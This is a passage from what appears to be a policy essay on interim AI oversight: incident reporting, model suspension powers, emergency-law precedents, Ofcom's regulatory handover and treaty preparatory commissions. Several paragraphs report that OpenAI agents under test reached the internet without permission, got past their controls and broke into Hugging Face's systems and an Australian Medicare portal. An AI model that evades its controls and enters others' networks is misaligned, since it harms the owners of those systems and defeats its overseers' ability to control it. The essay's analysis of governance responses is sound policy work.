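4. A named official, with a named substitute, can order the developer to suspend a particular model, test or feature for up to 14 days. The order gives reasons in writing, and the developer can challenge it in court immediately.
5. Within 90 days, someone other than the developer publishes an account of what happened.

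People need a single contact point because they may not know at first what kind of incident they have. Hugging Face treated the July breach as a crime and called the police, while OpenAI sent the Medicare report to an inbox for software flaws. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and only later as a case of models pursuing a goal in ways nobody wanted.

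With this procedure, the Australian government would have known about the Medicare breach by 15 August instead of 10 September, and the prime minister's office would have heard five weeks earlier than it did. But 15 August is still 57 days after the break-in. The longest part of the delay was the time the developer took to notice, which only better monitoring inside the company can shorten, not a reporting deadline.

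The second trigger in the reporting rule, a model getting past its controls, could have made more difference to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A report to officials at that point would have given them a reason to ask how OpenAI was responding. It might also have strengthened the position of employees who were already worried. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two of them had told executives the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly.

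Such a low threshold could produce far more reports than a small body could read. Models probably try to get around controls quite often, and most attempts fail. Limiting the duty to successful attempts would help, as would a one-page form. Companies may also report more readily if the law states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission already says this about reports under Article 55.

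Keeping the model is as important as keeping the logs. A frightened company might delete a dangerous prototype, and investigators could never find out why it behaved as it did. OpenAI instead encrypted its prototype and locked it away, and an interim law should require companies to do the same.

The Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Evaluation Report*, on an earlier cyberattack on a prescription company, is a usable Australian precedent for the public account. The government's cyber office led the work and consulted state governments, the health industry and MediSecure. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is unusually detailed, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. But OpenAI decided what to include, and the public learned of the two employees' warnings from journalists a month later.

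The suspension power would let an Australian official order OpenAI to stop offering a model in Australia, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was running inside the company, presumably abroad. Only the developer's home government can reliably stop an internal test, and the U.S. government's AI testing centre has no power to do so. Soares reported in July that American lawmakers were proposing to require developers to build in a "kill switch" for severe risks. A kill switch would guarantee that a model can be stopped, but a law would still have to specify who may order its use.

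### Emergency powers that stay

A power that lets a single official suspend a model is easy to defend during a crisis, but officials could easily abuse it once the crisis has passed. Emergency laws elsewhere have often lasted much longer than lawmakers promised.

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The government could keep it going for only 12 days without a vote in parliament. Parliament extended it six times, until November 2017, and then put milder versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a signature. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

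Expiry dates alone are therefore weak protection. The American rule fails because the person who has the power also renews it. The French case is more worrying, because an elected parliament decided on renewal and still kept extending the emergency. Voting to end an emergency is risky for politicians, who will get the blame if another attack follows. The temptation to renew would be stronger with AI because models, unlike a flood that recedes, keep getting more capable, and an official can always cite a new model as a reason to extend the powers.

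Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is much stricter. Emergency regulations made under it lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers avoided the Act and used other laws that gave them more freedom. If the safeguards on an interim AI power are too strict, a government may likewise use export controls or another equally blunt tool instead.

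The suspension power in the procedure is less dangerous than these examples because it applies to one model at a time and cannot restrict the public. It could still give an official leverage over a company the government dislikes, so a court, rather than the official, should decide on any extension beyond 14 days, and the official should have to bring new evidence to suspend the same model again. The court may sometimes lift a suspension too early, but that risk seems acceptable for most cyber incidents, where the developer can repair its controls within weeks. For a model that has given someone real help with a biological weapon, the law could allow a longer first order, perhaps 60 days, because the court will need time to hear experts and a mistake could not be undone.

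## Ending the interim, and what happens when the body never arrives

A court can lift a single suspension order, but the interim arrangement should end only when the permanent body can do the work. Ending it too early leaves nobody able to act on the next incident, while waiting too long lets a caretaker keep powers that lawmakers meant to grant for a year or two. Sometimes the permanent body never arrives, and the temporary arrangement has to fill in for decades.

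### Testing whether a body is ready

The National Audit Office published its review of Ofcom's readiness, *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), three months before the Online Safety Act became law. The auditors counted 346 people working on online safety and praised the early research. But Ofcom still had to write more than 40 codes and guidance documents, and it had no settled budget for 2024–25. The auditors concluded that Ofcom had done what it reasonably could by then, and that the new system would be fully working in 2025 at the earliest. The main duties started that year, but extra duties for the largest platforms were still outstanding at the end of 2025.

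Ofcom's staffing figures show how a readiness target can move. In 2020 Ofcom expected to need almost 350 extra people. By early 2023 it expected to need more than 450, partly because the government had widened the bill. In 2025–26 it had about 550, according to *Internet: Safety*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). If the law had defined readiness as 350 people in post, Ofcom would almost have met the target in March 2023 while being much too small for the job.

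An audit of this kind mostly counts staff, money, plans and documents. It is good at finding a missing budget, but a count of testers doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous ability. An AI body should therefore also have to do some realistic work before it takes over, for example:

| Power | Trial | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | A developer volunteers its records of a past incident, with some removed | Staff identify the missing records within 30 days |
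| Test models | Another team hides a dangerous ability in a model | Testers find it before the review deadline |
| Suspend a model | Someone reports an invented break-in at 2 am on a Sunday | Lawyers have a valid draft order within 24 hours |
| Impose a fine | Staff argue an invented case before a retired judge | The judge would uphold the fine |
| Keep secrets | The national cyber agency tries to steal a test result | The attempt fails, or staff notice it quickly |

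The pass marks are suggestions, but lawmakers should set the final ones before the trials, when nobody knows the results. Each power could start once the body has passed the trial for it, so that a shortage of biologists would not delay the power to demand documents. Neither the body nor its minister should run the trials, since both want the body to pass. The national auditor could run them with borrowed AI specialists.

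### How Ofcom replaced its own rules

Ofcom had regulated video-sharing platforms based in Britain, such as OnlyFans, under an older law. The Online Safety Act covered these platforms and perhaps 100,000 other services, so the old rules had to end at some point. The dates in the table come mainly from Ofcom's *The UK's video-sharing platforms regime* and *Repeal of the VSP regime* (2024).

| Date | What happened |
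|---|---|
| 1 November 2020 | The old video rules take effect |
| October 2021 | Ofcom publishes its guidance on them |
| 26 October 2023 | The Online Safety Act becomes law |
| 10 January 2024 | The transition begins, with existing platforms under both laws |
| 2 September 2024 | The six months' minimum notice of repeal starts |
| 17 March 2025 | Ofcom can enforce the first safety duties of the new Act |
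| 25 July 2025 | The new child-safety duties apply and the old rules end |

Parliament left the repeal date to a minister, who had to give at least six months' notice. The minister waited for Ofcom's child-safety codes, so the old protections for children lasted until the new ones began. A fixed date would have been a guess, because the Act became law eight months later than the government had planned.

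During the transition, Schedule 17 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* kept existing platforms under the old safety rules and exempted them from most of the new duties. But they had to answer Ofcom's information requests under the new Act, so Ofcom could learn about them before it had to judge them by the new standards.

The schedule was less sensible for new platforms. A platform that launched after 10 January 2024 came only under the new Act, whose safety duties Ofcom could not enforce until March 2025. A new video platform could therefore go up to fourteen months without enforceable safety duties while its older competitors had them. A platform that gave up video-sharing and later resumed it was also exempt from the old rules. No one appears to have exploited this, but an AI law with the same wording would exempt the newest models, which are usually the most capable. Applying the old rules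 to everyone until an authority can enforce the new ones would close the gap.

The government also told existing platforms to start their risk assessments from 2 September 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Updated: VSP regime repealed from 26 July 2025* notes that the guidelines for those assessments were not yet available then. This did little harm, because each platform had until three months after Ofcom published the relevant guidance to finish.

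Schedule 17 lets Ofcom finish any investigation it had notified a company about before the repeal. It can still demand more information for those cases and fine companies that refuse. But if Ofcom had first learned in August 2025, after the repeal, of a breach from the previous spring, it apparently could not have opened a case under the old rules. That would be a serious weakness in an AI law, since OpenAI did not find the Medicare break-in until weeks later, while reviewing old test runs. A savings clause for AI should cover every breach before the handover, whenever it is discovered.

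Ofcom kept using its old powers until nearly the end of the transition. Its history of the video rules lists four fines, three of them issued during the transition, including £1.875 million for TikTok in July 2024 and £1.05 million for the owner of OnlyFans in March 2025. Three of the four fines were for failing to answer a request for information or answering it inaccurately. The first fine, of £2,000, came in May 2023, two and a half years after the rules took effect.

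### Records that the old body may not be free to share

Ofcom kept its own files because it ran both the old and new systems. An AI handover is more likely to involve two organisations, such as a testing institute that companies work with voluntarily and a regulator that can fine them. The institute may have signed a non-disclosure agreement that bars it from sharing its results with anyone else. A whistleblower may have spoken to one official on the condition that the official tell nobody else.

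A founding law can override such promises, but companies that expect this may tell the institute less in the meantime. It is better to address this when the agreements are first made. Each one could state that a successor body will receive the results under the same duty of secrecy, and whether it may use them as evidence. Incident reports and open cases should move on the transfer date regardless. The two teams could also repeat one old test together, because written results rarely include the reasons for every choice the testers made.

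### The first public case

Ofcom opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps in the first seven months that it could enforce the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2025). In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for ignoring two requests for information. Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act* calls this the first fine under the Act.

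Ofcom's case against 4chan was a sensible first one, because it is easy to establish whether a company has answered a letter. It was less successful as a show of strength, because 4chan is American, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a US court. Other companies did react to Ofcom's investigations. Two file-sharing services installed software that recognises known images of child abuse, and four more blocked British users instead of complying. Ofcom's fines also grew quickly. The fifth, against Kick Online Entertainment, was £800,000, according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*.

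A new AI body could likewise take as its first case a late or incomplete answer, preferably from a developer with staff or large customers in the country. It should publish the decision and how long each step took. It is much better to discover a flaw in the procedure during a dispute over a missing document than during an emergency suspension.

### Two temporary bodies that finished

International organisations take longer to start than national ones because enough states must first ratify the treaty. Sixty-one states signed the constitution of the World Health Organization in July 1946, but it took effect only in April 1948. An Interim Commission of eighteen states did the organisation's work until then.

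Cholera broke out in Egypt in September 1947 and killed about 20,000 people within months. The commission had taken over staff, money and duties from older health bodies, including that of the League of Nations, so it could help Egypt get vaccine from abroad and keep other governments informed. Egypt wanted the help, so the commission did not need to compel anyone. A developer whose model has broken into someone else's network may be less willing to cooperate with an interim AI body.

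From 1993, the preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote inspection manuals, bought equipment and trained inspectors. The treaty was to take effect 180 days after any sixty-five states had ratified it. Hungary became the sixty-fifth in October 1996, which set the start date at 29 April 1997. The United States had not yet ratified and risked having no say in the new organisation's first decisions. The Senate approved the treaty five days before the start date. By the time inspections began in June, the commission had handed over its property and records and dissolved.

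### GATT's forty-seven years

Twenty-three countries agreed on tariff cuts in 1947 while still negotiating the charter of an International Trade Organization (ITO). Rather than wait for the charter, they began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally in January 1948. More than fifty countries signed the charter that March, but the US Congress never approved it, and President Truman's administration stopped seeking approval in December 1950. GATT stayed in place until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and its staff formally belonged throughout to an interim commission for the failed ITO.

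GATT worked surprisingly well. Its membership grew to 128, and rich countries' average tariffs on industrial goods fell from perhaps 20 percent to below 5 percent.

But the negotiators had drafted it to cover a short wait. Members had to follow a large part of the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States relied on this grandfathering until 1979 to put duties on subsidised imports without first showing that they harmed American producers. Any member, including the loser, could also block a ruling in a dispute. That rule lasted for decades, until the new organisation removed it.

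### What the test-ban commission can and cannot do

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until forty-four named states have ratified it. By 2025 nine had not, including the United States, China, India and North Korea. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any of the forty-four can block the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, whereas no single country could block the chemical weapons treaty.

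The preparatory commission has meanwhile built most of the monitoring network the treaty calls for. Around 300 stations either detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air or sample the air for radioactive particles and gas. The commission sends the data to every state that has signed the treaty. Its stations recorded all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The commission cannot inspect a suspicious site. Under the treaty, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres if thirty of the fifty-one members of an executive council agreed, but the council will not exist until the treaty takes effect. Inspections matter because sensor data can be inconclusive. After North Korea's test in 2009, the stations located the explosion but found none of the radioactive gas that would have proved it was nuclear. For now, the commission can only rehearse inspections, as it did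 in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a body that could use satellite images and electricity consumption to estimate where companies train large models, but could not enter a data centre to see what they were training. It would learn less from this remote monitoring than the test-ban commission learns from seismometers, because a data centre looks much the same whatever it computes.

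### Applying a treaty before it takes effect

States can apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it takes effect. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

A state is legally bound by treaty duties it accepts provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but had agreed to apply it provisionally. In 2014 arbitrators applying the treaty ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in 2025. Provisional application can also start quickly. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it agreed to apply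 the treaty during the thirty days before it entered into force for Syria, and inspectors arrived within that time.

A fair objection to provisional application is that it lets a government bind a country before its parliament has approved the treaty. To address this, treaties often limit the provisional duties to what national law already allows, and that limit produced both GATT's exceptions and much of the litigation over Yukos. Provisional application also doesn't bind states that refuse to take part in the treaty. North Korea would not admit test-ban inspectors under a provisional duty it had never accepted.

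### Britain's missing AI law

The British government promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. According to press reports at the time, summarised by the Tony Blair Institute, a bill was expected to turn companies' voluntary safety promises into law and make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length public body. By early December 2026 there was still no such bill.

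Ministers had given different signals during the autumn. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, kept the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". A fortnight later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. On 12 October Narayan went further, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that "We will legislate wherever necessary." The minister recalled that Britain's early factory laws had achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833.

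The government's closest thing to a legislative plan is an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed considering how the bill could help officials learn of serious AI incidents and near misses. In a comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passed the clause in that form, the government would have powers over frontier developers before any regulator existed.

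A wider law looks unlikely for now. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release. Reynolds argued that Britain might lose access to the best models. This is possible, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell in the EU, where the AI Office can already fine them or recall a model. Britain is a smaller market, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

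Two parliamentary committees want the opposite. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the human rights committee asked in September for a new oversight body with enforcement powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including that nobody can require access to a model, demand an incident report or halt a deployment. It also points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing if a company and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether a model is safe.

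*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes the more drastic step of turning the institute into a licensing authority. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The plan contains no interim arrangement. If the licensing duty began before the institute could process applications, training above the threshold would have to stop in Britain. Delaying the duty until the institute was ready would leave developers unrestrained in the meantime.

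### A preparatory commission for AI

Reynolds and the critics agree that one country cannot manage frontier AI alone. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The business committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. Neither the appeal nor the inquiry settles what would happen between the signing of an agreement and the first inspection.

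People who call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency have mostly described the finished agency too. The IAEA itself began with a preparatory commission of eighteen states, which started work the day the agency's statute opened for signature in October 1956 and could borrow money from the United Nations. The agency was running within a year.

An AI treaty could copy this. From the day the treaty was signed, a commission could receive incident reports, agree on common test methods, train inspectors and rehearse inspections in countries that invited it. Signatories could provisionally apply the duty to report incidents, which needs no inspectors, and leave compulsory inspections until the treaty took effect.

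The condition for taking effect is harder to choose. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers, so negotiators will be tempted to name both, as the nuclear test ban's negotiators named the forty-four. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required ratification by fifty-five states, including industrialised states that together produced at least 55 percent of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. A share of computing power would work less well, because the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI computing, and any threshold above half would still give it a veto. Requiring only a set number of states, as the chemical weapons treaty did, would at least let the others start and put some pressure on the United States and China.

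### Whether a good interim removes the pressure to finish

Governments have less reason to complete a permanent body if the temporary one already gives them most of what they want. By 1950 American exporters had their tariff cuts from GATT and little reason to fight for a charter that many of them disliked. A government that has signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty still receives the monitoring data. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has early access to American models under a voluntary arrangement. A law was supposed to follow, but officials fear that creating a regulator could end that access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

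Other evidence suggests that this effect is limited. The health and chemical weapons commissions were competent, yet both gave way to permanent organisations within four and a half years. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, when most of the monitoring network did not exist, so the network's success cannot explain that vote. The network's record since then has weakened one of the senators' main objections, that nobody could detect cheating. Opposition from a few governments and badly chosen entry conditions explain the two long gaps better than the quality of the interim work does. Keeping an interim arrangement weak to create pressure would also be reckless, because the public would bear the risk while politicians argued.

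Drafters have three main ways to keep up the pressure without weakening the interim.

| Remedy | How it works | What happened elsewhere | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Interim powers end on a set day unless lawmakers renew them | US chemical-plant security rules lapsed in 2023 with no replacement | Protection ends even if the successor is not ready |
| Automatic trigger | The next stage starts once a condition is met | The chemical weapons treaty began 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification | Whoever controls the condition can prevent it |
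| Reporting duty | Officials must regularly explain the delay | Test-ban states have met about every two years since 1999 to promote ratification | Nothing follows from a bad report |

Reporting is the easiest remedy to adopt but the weakest by itself, as the test-ban meetings show. An expiry date is stronger, but if the interim powers lapse entirely, a company that dislikes the future regulator only has to wait. An automatic trigger works best when it makes delay harmful to those who can end the delay, as the approaching start of the chemical weapons treaty did for the United States.

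The invented Frontier AI Act could combine these approaches. Suppose a minister holds the suspension power until the new agency passes its trial, which it should do by 1 March 2028. The national auditor reports every six months on which trials the agency has passed. If the agency is still not ready on 1 September 2028, the power moves to the head of the telecoms regulator, so a minister who wants to keep the power gains nothing by underfunding the agency. If the agency is not ready by March 2029, developers cannot release a new model until an approved outside laboratory has finished its biological tests, which would give the industry a reason to press for a well-staffed agency.

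Like default-hold generally, the last step could delay harmless models if there are too few laboratories. Developers might also put their effort into getting the step repealed. A later parliament can postpone any of these dates, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, but only by a public vote, with the auditor's reports available to it.
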